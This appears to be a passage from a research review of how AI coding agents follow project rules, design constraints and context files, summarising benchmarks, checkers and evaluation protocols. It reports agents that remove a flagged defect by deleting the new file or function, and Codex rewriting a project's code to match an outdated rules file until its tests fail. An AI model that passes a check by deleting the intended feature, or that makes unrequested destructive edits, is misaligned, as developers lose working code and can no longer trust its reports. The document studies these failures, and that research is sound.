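| | Satisfied the design | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Failed the tests | 27.7% | 29.6% |

So 53% of the passing patches satisfied the design, compared with 48% of the failing ones. Knowing whether a patch passed the tests hardly helps to predict whether it satisfied the design.

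Yu and colleagues summarize each such table with *Cramér's V*, a measure of how strongly two classifications go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if either one completely determines the other. For a table with two rows and two columns,

V = √(χ² / n),

where n is the number of patches and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the two classifications were unrelated. Across seven combinations of agent and model, V ranged from 0 to about 0.12.

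An agent called Lingxi running on Kimi K2 had a V of only 0.12, yet 36% of its passing patches satisfied the design, compared with 24% of its failing ones. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but passing patches did at least slightly better in six of the seven combinations. I therefore think a weak positive relationship is more likely than none, but it is far too weak for tests to replace a check of the design.

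Yu and colleagues write that they left out patches where no constraint applied, but their published percentages reproduce the reported values of V when those patches count as not satisfying the design. The relationship between passing tests and breaking a rule could therefore be stronger or weaker than reported.

Errors by the model judges would make the relationship look weaker than it is. The judges agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample. If one verdict in five were wrong at random, a true V of 0.2, which is still weak, would appear as roughly 0.12.

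SWE-Shield may have found a separate property of code, or just gaps in the tests. Running the Django tests on PostgreSQL could have exposed the duplicates, so that example is partly a missing test. Other constraints concern the code's structure rather than its behavior. In one task, the project wanted contributors to reuse its existing minimum and maximum functions, but the agent sometimes used its own version of the logic even after receiving this rule. If that version returns the right answers, tests of those answers can't detect the violation.

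### Two patches that pass the same test

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two properties more directly in *SWE-Gate* and graded the agents with executable tests instead of model judges. They too started with code review comments. They then planted bugs in open-source Python projects so that each repair had to respect a rule like the one in the original review.

In one task, a function that exports tables silently accepts a data type that the export format doesn't support. The repair must make the function raise an error, and an additional rule requires the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch that raises an error without naming the type fixes the bug but breaks the rule.

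Every task comes with two reference patches, one that breaks the rule and one that follows it. He and colleagues kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Rule test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | pass | not required |
| With the planted bug | fail | not required |
| Repaired, but breaks the rule | pass | fail |
| Repaired, and follows the rule | pass | pass |

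The third row shows that a working repair can violate the rule. The fourth shows that a repair can work and also follow the rule, so an agent doesn't have to break the rule to complete the task. The benchmark has 303 such tasks from 75 projects. Its builders rejected any task in which every plausible repair would also have followed the rule, so the benchmark doesn't show how often working repairs break project rules in ordinary work.

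Four models then attempted the tasks with the rule provided. Together they produced 644 repairs that passed the functional test, and 221 of these (34%) broke the rule. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, broke it in 29.5% of its passing repairs.

Without the rule, 54.6% of GPT-5.5's working repairs happened to comply, compared with 70.5% with the rule. GPT-5.5's rate of working repairs hardly changed, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. Yu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that violated a constraint fell from 37% to 31%, but test scores dropped for every model except GPT-5.

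### When structural rules cost working code

In *Constraint Decay* by Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), which Ghimire and Damian cite, additional structural constraints had a larger effect, cutting the share of tests passed by 27 points on average. The May preprint and the abstract of the version presented at a conference in October both give the drop as 30 points.

The agents all had to build the server for the same web application, which lets users publish articles and comment on them. The required behavior never changed, and the same 291 checks tested it each time. The lowest level prescribed only a web framework. The highest also prescribed four layers of code with a fixed direction of dependency, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

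The 30-point figure is an average over eight combinations of model and agent software that did well at the lowest level. The most resilient combination, using MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 95.6% of checks passed to 78.6%. The least resilient, using Qwen3-Coder-Next, fell from 73.0% to 27.6%.

Requiring PostgreSQL caused most of the loss, lowering the score by 19.3 points on average, compared with 9.1 for the layers and less than 2 for the access library. A server that has to work with a real database is harder to write than one that can store its data in any way. Much of the drop may therefore come from the harder programming task and have little to do with following rules.

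The agents rarely broke the rules. A run that violated the required structure scored zero, but removing this penalty only reduced the average drop from 30 points to 28. Among runs that passed tests under constraints, at most 0.7% had the wrong structure. By contrast, SWE-Shield's agents often passed the tests while breaking the design.

The difference probably comes from the kind of rules tested. Dente and colleagues stated at most three structural rules in the prompt, and a program checked them by looking for text patterns such as folder names and imports, so an agent could satisfy the rule about the access library by importing the library without using it. SWE-Shield's agents normally had to work out unstated rules that depend on the circumstances. Agents seem able to follow a few explicit, visible rules, with some loss in how well the code works, but they often miss rules that a reviewer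 would have to explain.

### Realistic rules, fewer rules and newer models

The MTAC-IFBench rules can seem artificial. One example in its list of categories requires every reply to end with "meow~". The model that added rules to the projects was instructed to choose ones that an agent would probably break unless told about them, and it could choose unconventional ones. This makes the test demanding, but a company can't infer from the scores how often an agent would break the company's own, more ordinary rules.

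The problem persists even with realistic rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from the contribution policies in real projects' documentation. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model released in July 2026, violated 44.7% of them. Part of the reason is that agents usually don't look for the policies. Even when explicitly told to search for them, they did so in only 28.9% of runs. Giving agents the policies directly raised compliance by just 8.75% on average, so most of the violations must have another cause.

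The number of rules is a more serious objection. Thirteen rules at once is a lot, and in MTAC-IFBench the number grows with the length of the project, so their effects are hard to separate. *ComplexIF* (2026) varied the two independently, using one to three program-checked constraints in conversations of four to ten turns. Models kept track of the constraints as the conversation grew, but each additional constraint lowered the share of tasks they passed. This suggests that a long project with few rules might show little decay. The comparison is imperfect, because a conversation lacks the growing body of code an agent must keep consistent.

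Most of the models in these studies have also been superseded, and stronger ones probably do better. In SWE-Gate, the share of working repairs that followed the rule rose from 46.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 70.5% for GPT-5.5. But compliance rises less than test scores do. On SWE-Shield's harder issues, the best of four models passed the tests about three times as often as the worst (43% against 13%), while the share of patches that satisfied the design ranged only from about 40% to 50%.

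Better information about a project can also raise compliance. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that supplies an agent with a project's norms. It raised overall compliance by 7% to 11% over the baseline for all three models tested. The gains were 32% to 45% for norms about what a contribution should include, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

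## Project rules written for agents, compared with the code in 3,346 repositories

The benchmarks in the previous section test whether agents follow a given set of rules. In a real project, developers write the rules in a context file, and the code may not match them. Ghimire and Damian measured how often the code matches the rules in 3,346 open-source projects, which have 3,602 context files in total.

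### How the study checked the files

The study covers two kinds of statement. A *path claim* names a file or folder, as in "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A *dependency rule* limits what one part of a system may import, as in "code in pgqueuer/core/ must not import from pgqueuer/adapters/".

A program collected 41,090 path claims by looking for paths written as code or drawn in folder diagrams, then searched for each path in the project's files. Ghimire and Damian also replayed every commit that changed a context file and recorded whether each path existed when the claim first appeared and whether the path later disappeared.

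Dependency rules needed more interpretation. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 357 of them as dependency rules and translated each into a list of the folders it covers and the imports it forbids. About half were too vague to check, for example because they named parts of the system that matched no folder. The rest yielded 184 checkable rules from 115 projects, and Ghimire reviewed every one by hand. An ordinary program then compared the rules with the import statements in the code, much as a reflexion model compares a diagram with the code.

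### Accurate paths

The program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths in context files, but many of these were not errors. Some were examples, and others were files that the project generates when it runs. Ghimire examined a sample of 180 missing paths and judged 42% of them to be real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of

0.053 × 0.42 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

The same method gives 3.5% for the projects' READMEs, the introductory files that developers write for people.

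Slightly more than half of the real errors were there from the start. Some named folders from a planned layout that nobody built. The other errors were claims that went stale when someone moved or deleted the file. By the end of the study, developers or their agents had fixed 61% of all stale claims, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The unfixed ones had been wrong for a median of 59 days by then. The study followed each claim for a median of only 1.7 months, so it can't show how accurate these files remain over years.

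*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found that context files in 23% of 356 repositories referred to code that no longer existed. This higher figure is compatible with Ghimire and Damian's because it is a share of repositories, while theirs is a share of claims. Projects in their sample make about 13 path claims on average. If each claim had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, about a quarter of projects with 13 claims would have at least one error (1 − 0.978^13 ≈ 0.25).

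### Rules that the code already broke

The dependency rules were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them. Nearly all of those 33 were still broken at the end of the study. Only four rules held at first and broke later.

The true share is probably higher than 18%, because the import checker misses some violations. Ghimire looked closely at 40 of the 129 rules that seemed to hold throughout and found violations of five. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 would be broken, and the total would be roughly 27%.

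In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the forbidden imports were older than the project's first context file. These projects had never followed their rules, so they had not drifted from them. Many of the rules seem to describe a design the team wanted to reach. One file told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a standard JSON package from its business code, which imported the package 107 times at both dates. A checker would report both projects as violating their rules, although the first was making progress.

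Ghimire and Damian also looked at commits to code that the rules covered, comparing those with traces of a coding agent, such as a co-author line, to the rest. Five of the 1,728 agent-assisted commits (0.29%) added a forbidden import, as did nine of the 5,752 other commits (0.16%).

Fourteen cases are too few to show whether agents break rules more often. Within projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2. Leaving out one project could move the estimate as low as 1.9 or as high as 5.4. Some agents also leave no trace, so the comparison group includes some agent-assisted commits. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would require about 54,000 commits, seven times as many as they had.

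### When the text and the code disagree

An agent in the JSON project reads a rule against the package and then sees the package throughout the code. A human newcomer would probably ask a colleague whether to follow the rule or the existing code. Ghimire and Damian didn't test what agents do in this situation, but two experiments published in October 2026 did.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a feature that they could write in two ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When the prompt told them to follow existing conventions and all the existing code used the option they didn't normally prefer, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 runs. In four open-source projects, where the prompt gave no guidance on the choice, they still copied the nearby code in most cases.

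A written rule reversed this. When the rule said it took precedence over the existing code, agents produced working code that followed the rule in 59 of 60 runs.

The experiment also shows how an application can end up with several conventions. The test application had one group of files for tasks and another for projects. When the groups used different conventions, agents working on tasks followed the task files in 96% of runs. Likewise, an agent extending the clinic's calendar module would probably copy that module's way of reporting failures, even if the other three modules shared a different one.

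Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested outdated context files. In each of 40 small Python projects, the file specified one convention and the code used another. For example, the file might require printing messages to the screen while the code wrote them to a log. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex went further and rewrote the project's code to fit the file. All but three of those 20 runs ended with the project's tests failing.

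Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the rules file as an instruction and the code as output from a tool that reads files. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a file or web page. This training also leads agents to prioritize outdated rules over current code.

The paper's remedy is one sentence in the user's instruction file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report every inconsistency it finds. With this sentence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and no longer rewrote it.

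This works when the file is out of date but would backfire when the rule is a goal. In the project that was removing MUI, agents following the sentence would keep using MUI. No general order of priority can handle both cases, so the file has to make clear which rules are goals. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Asking agents to report inconsistencies helps in both cases, since people can then correct the file or explain the rule.

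### Whether context files help

Even an accurate context file may not improve an agent's work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files. These files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. Both kinds made agents take more steps, and the generated files increased costs by 23%.

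The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. Overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant files sooner, so path claims, which are usually accurate, seem to help agents little. The instructions that change their behavior include rules that the code often contradicts.

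This study measures success by whether code passes tests, but SWE-Shield found that passing tests is weak evidence that a patch respects a project's design. A context file could therefore make an agent's code fit the project better without changing its test score. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves conclude that the files are useful for specifying unusual practices.

Other results are mixed. Ghimire and Damian cite *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) as another controlled study that found little or no gain and a higher cost. They also cite a study in which AGENTS.md files reduced both running time and the amount of text agents produced.

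In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which rules help. They ran Claude Code on 58 repair tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set or rule files picked at random from GitHub. They suggest that having any rules at all makes the agent more careful, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation. In their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, so its score without rules varied by about as much as the supposed benefit.

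The researchers also removed the 18 rules in the chosen set one at a time. Removing any one of three rules lowered the success rate by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any one of four others raised it by more than five points, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the code style. Dependency rules are usually prohibitions too, so this is weak evidence that they help. But the pattern disappears when counting only changes of more than ten points, and the study measured whether agents passed tests, not whether they obeyed the rules.

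McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, directly measured how often agents follow a rule. The study covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with a context file that contained a rule to start every function with a particular comment. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect, and compliance in the main experiment stayed between about 60% and 68%. The result for length seems to conflict with the OpenAI team's experience that one big AGENTS.md failed, but a single rule about a comment is much simpler than a real project's rules.

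Compliance did fall as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance, meaning the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, by 5.6% on average. An agent that started at 75% compliance, or odds of 3 to 1, would have odds of

3 × 0.944^10 ≈ 1.69

ten functions later, which is a compliance rate of about 63%. So although rules in context files last better than rules given in conversation, agents can still lose track of them within one session. McMillan noticed this trend only while analyzing the data, and it varied by task. Compliance fell steeply while agents built a dashboard but showed no steady decline while they added a login system.

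### Turning rules into checks

A program can apply a rule equally reliably to every function. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns the rules in a context file into programs that check them. The tool extracts each rule along with the headings above it, which may limit where the rule applies. A language model then clarifies the rule, and the tool generates a check. Checks for rules about how to work intercept the agent's actions, those for rules about code analyze the code's structure, and those for dependency rules examine the graph of imports. A language model checks architectural rules that require judgment.

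*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports that ContextCov raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures from a personal repository, with and without the fix for each. In one, an agent added a new instruction file but did not update the file count in the documentation. The mistake returned when the automatic check was off, and the check caught it every time. In three other cases, the newer model avoided the mistake even without the fix. Each condition had only three runs, but the result suggests that some rules become unnecessary as models improve.

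Checks also have to handle rules that the code already breaks. A strict check in the JSON project would have reported 107 violations on its first day. Ghimire and Damian therefore recommend that such tools allow known exceptions and unfinished migrations.

### A checker that reports violations to the agent

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested what agents do with a checker's findings. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of 30 proposed changes to ten open-source projects and left the other five changes correct. One type of defect was data-handling code that imported code from the web interface. Another was a new command without the test that the project requires.

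Claude Code then tried to repair the changes with three models, five times each. In one condition, it was told only to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no ready-made fix. It could also make a second attempt if violations remained. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the new feature.

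| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with checker | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

The gains are large, but they don't show that checks work better than written rules. CodeAssure already had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the defects broke. Agents working alone usually had to guess them, because only four of the ten projects had context files. A fairer test would have given a third group of agents the same rules as text. The SWE-Gate results suggest that text alone would have closed only part of the gap, since agents in that benchmark often broke a rule even when they had it. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, though the defects and scoring criteria were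 set before any agent ran.

Agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. Fable, the largest model, did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone. If the study had counted every run in which the defect was gone, Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45%. CodeAssure therefore also reports when an agent deletes a file that the change added. Wynter tested this feature by turning it off:

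| Model | Feature removed, alone | With checker, deletion check off | With checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The deletion check detects only missing or emptied files. In two of the proposed changes, both in Python, agents sometimes kept the file but deleted the function that broke the rule. The code then followed the dependency rule and passed the deletion check, but it no longer did what the developer wanted.

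An incomplete checker can make an agent's work worse. One change broke four calls to a function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four every time without the checker.

On the five correct changes, the checker reported no problems, and the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Without the checker, the agents edited the code in most runs, and Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of 25. Different instructions may explain much of this, since the agents without the checker were told to look for problems.

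Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many changes as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. The saving comes from using Sonnet, which on its own matched Fable's repair rate at about a fifteenth of the cost. Adding the checker doubled Sonnet's repair rate and nearly tripled its cost per change. These figures include the cost of running the checker, but not its license or the work of giving it each project's rules.

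## Build-and-Find: recovering the intended design from the finished code

A checker such as CodeAssure enforces only the rules it is given. *BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) tests a larger part of a design at once. If a codebase expresses its design clearly, an agent that has never seen the specification should be able to infer its requirements from the code. This matters most in projects that agents maintain, because an agent starting a new session has little information about the design beyond the code and its documentation.

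### How the protocol works

The test has four steps:

1. Lin prepares a specification of intended behaviors and design choices, along with 15 multiple-choice questions. Each correct answer traces back to a particular item in the specification.
2. One agent, the builder, receives the specification and writes a codebase.
3. Another agent, the finder, receives the codebase and the questions but not the specification. It inspects the files, chooses one of four options for each question and cites the code that supports its choice.
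4. An audit determines which of the 15 items the builder really implemented. Only those count toward the finder's score.

Without the audit, a finder that read the code correctly would lose points for the builder's omissions. A separate score, implementation coverage, measures the share of items the builder implemented.

There are two tasks, a small database and a small web server, both in the programming language Rust. One question about the web server concerns middleware, which is code that processes requests on their way to the part of the program that answers them, for example to log each request. The finder has to say how the program combines its pieces of middleware:

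- A: Each piece is an unnamed function in a list, and the program works through the list for every request.
- B: All pieces implement one shared interface, and the order in which they were registered sets the order in which they run, from outermost to innermost.
- C: A macro generates a different function for each route when the program compiles.
- D: The program uses the types of an existing library called tower.

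The specification requires B. In one codebase built by GPT-5.4-mini, one function collects the middleware into a list in the configured order, and another runs the list in that order. A finder that reads both functions can answer the question.

### Measuring how much a finder has to read

Accuracy is the share of scored questions a finder answers correctly. A finder can reach perfect accuracy on two codebases even if one takes far more searching, so Lin also measures inspection effort. This is the number of bytes of new material the finder retrieves from the codebase, plus the bytes of its search and read commands. The effort measure includes only runs in which the finder answers every scored question correctly.

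Finders have different habits, and one may open whole files where another searches for a few lines. Lin therefore compares builders only within the same finder and task. If c(b, f, t) is the average effort of finder f on builder b's code for task t, the ratio is

r(b, f, t) = c(b, f, t) / (the lowest such average for any builder, with the same f and t).

A builder's effort score, R, is the geometric mean of its ratios over all finders and tasks. A score of 1 means every finder needed the least effort on that builder's code.

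Suppose finder X retrieves 200 kilobytes from builder A's code and 300 from builder B's, while finder Y retrieves 80 and 100. Builder A scores 1, and builder B scores √(1.5 × 1.25) ≈ 1.37. Comparing X's raw figure for A's code (200 kilobytes) with Y's for B's code (100 kilobytes) would make B's code look easier to read, although both finders needed more effort for it.

### Results

Lin used six models, each at high and low reasoning effort, and each of the 12 resulting configurations served as both a builder and a finder. Each builder attempted each task twice, producing 48 codebases, of which 41 compiled. Six of the other seven were working projects in the wrong folder, and one contained no source code. Every finder inspected every compiling codebase three times, for 41 × 12 × 3 = 1,476 inspections.

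On the items that passed the audit, finders answered 98.9% of questions correctly. The builders differed more in effort and coverage:

| Builder | Effort score, high reasoning | Effort score, low reasoning | Coverage, high reasoning | Coverage, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 100% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.32 | 1.15 | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 100% | 100% |
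| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| MiMo 2.5 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 1.98 | 1.79 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Lin calculated the two effort columns separately, so they can't be compared with each other. Each of MiMo 2.5 Pro's effort scores is based on only one task. The lowest coverage, 70%, is mostly due to the project without source code. The builder with that score implemented 42 of 45 items (93%) on its other three codebases.

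At high reasoning effort, finders retrieved about 47% more material from Opus 4.7's code than from GPT-5.5's. Different finders agreed moderately about which codebases took more effort, so the scores reflect more than the search habits of a single agent. But the scores may partly reflect project length, because a finder that reads most of a short project retrieves few bytes whether or not the project is clear. Lin observed that OpenAI's models generally wrote more concise projects with shorter READMEs, while Claude models more often explained the architecture at length.

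### Finders that never saw the code

As a control, Lin gave finders the questions without any codebase. They answered 97.2% correctly. Finders with the code answered 96.7% correctly, counting questions about items the builder hadn't implemented. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.2 points worse with the code to 2.6 points better. High accuracy therefore can't show that a finder read the intent from the code.

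One reason is that models share conventions. In the experiment on precedent, Zhu and colleagues also removed every relevant example from the repository and left the design choice open. Four agents from two providers then made the same choices, such as returning an ID as a number, in 359 of 360 runs. A builder could therefore ignore the specification and write the conventional design, and a finder could guess that design without reading the code and still get a perfect score.

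The answer options provide more clues. *BenchMarker* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, explains that a model can often pick the right option without seeing the question, for example by looking for the odd one out. In the middleware question, the correct option is clearly the longest. Finders also see all 15 questions together, so one question may help them answer another.

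Lin then asked eight of the harder-to-guess questions without options. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each answered them three times with a codebase and three times without. For the middleware question, the numbers of correct answers were:

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| With the code | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Without the code | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Across all eight questions, the finders answered correctly 38 times out of 48 with the code and 13 times without it. When given answer options, the same finders had answered all 48 correctly both with and without the code.

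The true gap is probably wider, because Lin later found that the codebases did not clearly implement three of the eight items. On one of these, about how the web server labels its metrics, finders did slightly worse with the code (2 of 6) than without it (3 of 6), perhaps because they described what the code actually did. Excluding those three items, finders scored 28 of 30 with the code and 9 of 30 without it.

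This is the study's best evidence that a codebase can convey its design to another agent, but the test was small, with one codebase per task. Lin graded the answers and could often tell which ones came from finders that had the code, because only those cited files. A language model graded the same answers and agreed with Lin on 82 of 96. Lin was stricter in most of the disagreements.

### Whether the other safeguards work

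Lin accepts that accuracy can't distinguish the codebases and counts a run's effort only if the run meets an accuracy requirement. That requirement is easy to meet without reading the code. If a finder without code has a 97.2% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will answer all 15 correctly in about 65% of runs (0.972^15 ≈ 0.65). A finder that guesses well and reads little can therefore meet the requirement with a low effort score.

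Comparing builders within one finder reduces this problem, because the finder's ability to guess is the same regardless of which builder wrote the code. The differences in effort probably reflect real differences between codebases. Their meaning is less certain, because Lin didn't test whether agents made better changes to the codebases with lower effort scores.

Lin also looked separately at the ten questions that finders without code answered least reliably. Accuracy on these was 91.8% without the code and 95.3% with it, but the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. Choosing the questions this way also biases the comparison in favor of the code, because some would have made the list only because finders without code did badly on them by chance. Finders with code would tend to do better on those questions even if the code didn't help.

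As another check, Lin sampled 72 correct answers and examined the code that the finders had cited. The code supported 65 of the answers. This shows that finders can usually locate relevant code, but a finder could guess the answer first and look for supporting code afterwards.

The audit of what builders had implemented was the weakest part. Of the 592 labels used for scoring, 589 came from agreement between two finders, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which could agree on a guess that the code didn't support. After finding errors, Lin had a model trace all 592 items in the source code, reviewed the ones it flagged, and withdrew 195 of the labels. This changed the range of coverage from 70–100% to 35–83%.

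On those 195 items, finders had still chosen the specification's answer 97.3% of the time. They reported the intended design almost as often when the code didn't clearly contain it as when it did. Some of the withdrawn labels reflect badly worded questions rather than missing features. Three questions account for 59 of them, and two of the three usually had a second correct option. But the result fits the control without code, so a score can be high even when the builder didn't follow the specification.

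Correcting the labels barely changed the effort ranking. The order stayed the same at high reasoning effort, and only the top two builders swapped places at low reasoning effort. The accuracy and coverage figures, however, are weak evidence of whether the code reflects the intent.

### Why guessable intent still matters

A conventional design needs less explanation because agents can guess part of the intent correctly, but those guesses can change when the model does. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that language models met an average of 41.1% of requirements that their prompts left out. When developers updated the model, performance got worse almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A project that relies on shared guesses could therefore drift from its intended design after a model update, even if nobody changed its rules.

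The unusual parts of a design also need the most protection. A later agent will probably keep the conventional parts without being told, but it may "correct" a deliberate exception. A test of mostly conventional choices includes few of the cases where an agent can learn the intended choice only from the code.

### A test that convention can't answer

Tests of how well agents understand existing code have had the same problem. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-QA-Pro* that access to the code often made little difference on earlier benchmarks. For their own benchmark, they used less popular projects and removed questions that models could answer without the code. On the remaining questions, exploring the code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 13 points. Questions about the reasons for a design were among the hardest.

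*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept popular projects but asked for written answers. Access to the code raised scores by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gain comes from the grading, which awards a third of the score for naming specific files and functions. The correct answers in both benchmarks also describe what existing code does, so even an agent that understands the code perfectly may not reveal whether its builder followed a specification.

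*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) made guessing harder by testing agents on artificial codebases with neutral file names such as mod_a.py. Each codebase had about 30 files and 15 or 16 planted constraints, such as a rule that one module may reach another only through a shared interface. Agents had 20 actions to explore each codebase. Sapunov scored the constraints they reported from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missed and false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 0.78, and Gemini 3 Flash did worst with 0.13. These results are preliminary and come from single runs on three codebases. They measure only how well agents recover a design, because a program generated the code.

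A better version of Build-and-Find would combine arbitrary choices like these with a real builder. For future tests, Lin recommends varying the specification between equally plausible designs, so that the most common design isn't always the right answer. For the clinic application, one version could require every module to raise an exception when something fails, and the other could require a returned status record. The measure would then be

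P(finder answers "exception" | the specification required exceptions) − P(finder answers "exception" | the specification required status records).

A finder that always guesses "exception" scores 1 − 1 = 0, even if that is the conventional guess. A score of 1 means the builder implemented the specified choice and the finder recovered it from the code every time. Builders should be able to produce both versions, since agents nearly always followed an explicit rule in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Those experiments also used programs to identify which design each agent had chosen, and doing the same here would avoid basing the audit on agreement among the finders.

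Even this test could miss the inconsistency in the original clinic application. If a finder is asked how the application reports failures, it might read only the accounts module and answer "by raising exceptions", without noticing that the other three modules do something else. Giving each module to a separate finder and comparing their answers would expose the difference.

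## Contradictions in long stories, documentation and course exercises

Researchers also look for contradictions in prose by comparing separate passages. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for fiction. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that each ask a language model for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others give an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

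### Five kinds of contradiction

A checker running on OpenAI's o4-mini model examines each story in four stages:

1. It scans the story for each of five categories of error and extracts passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, records where they occur and explains the conflict.
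4. It writes the results in a standard format that a program can count.

Li and colleagues give one example of a detected error from each category:

| Category | One passage | The passage it supposedly contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | A box of donated books has a label dated 1983. | The grandmother donated the books when Caroline was in middle school, in the late 1970s. |
| Characterization | The narrator began hitchhiking at 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned". | The narrator has been hitchhiking for about six years. |
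| World-building | The narrator lives under the ruins of a forgotten opera house. | One night, the opera house was "alive with anticipation". |
| Facts and details | Dorian has blue eyes. | Dorian and his twin have matching emerald eyes. |
| Narrative and style | A cabin trembles under the weight of Froshi's grief. | "I stood frozen", the narrator says in the same paragraph. |

The checker quotes its evidence, so a reader can check its verdicts. Three of these five are doubtful. The hitchhiker set out around 1990, so "about six years" is correct if the story takes place in 1996. The lively night at the opera house could be a memory from before it fell into ruin. A first-person narrator can describe a trembling cabin without changing the point of view. The quoted passages allow these readings, though the full stories might rule them out.

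### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories have more room for errors, so the main score is a density:

density = errors / (words / 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two errors scores 2/0.8 = 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. If the same model also writes a 10,000-word story with three errors, a 6,000-word story with one, and error-free stories of 8,000 and 800 words, it makes six errors in 32,800 words, or 6/3.28 ≈ 1.83 per 10,000. The paper's appendix combines the stories this way, but its formula for scoring models averages the individual story scores, which gives (2.5 + 3 + 1.67 + 0 + 0)/5 ≈ 1.43.

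The published scores fit the averaging formula, which gives short stories a lot of weight. One error in a 1,000-word story counts as 10 errors per 10,000 words. Here are six of the models:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story | Average words per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
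| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 0.34 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 0.20 | 1,624 |

The highest density is 32 times the lowest, but the models with densities above 3 all averaged fewer than 1,700 words per story. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they keep track of a long story. LongAlign-13B made fewer errors per story than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long.

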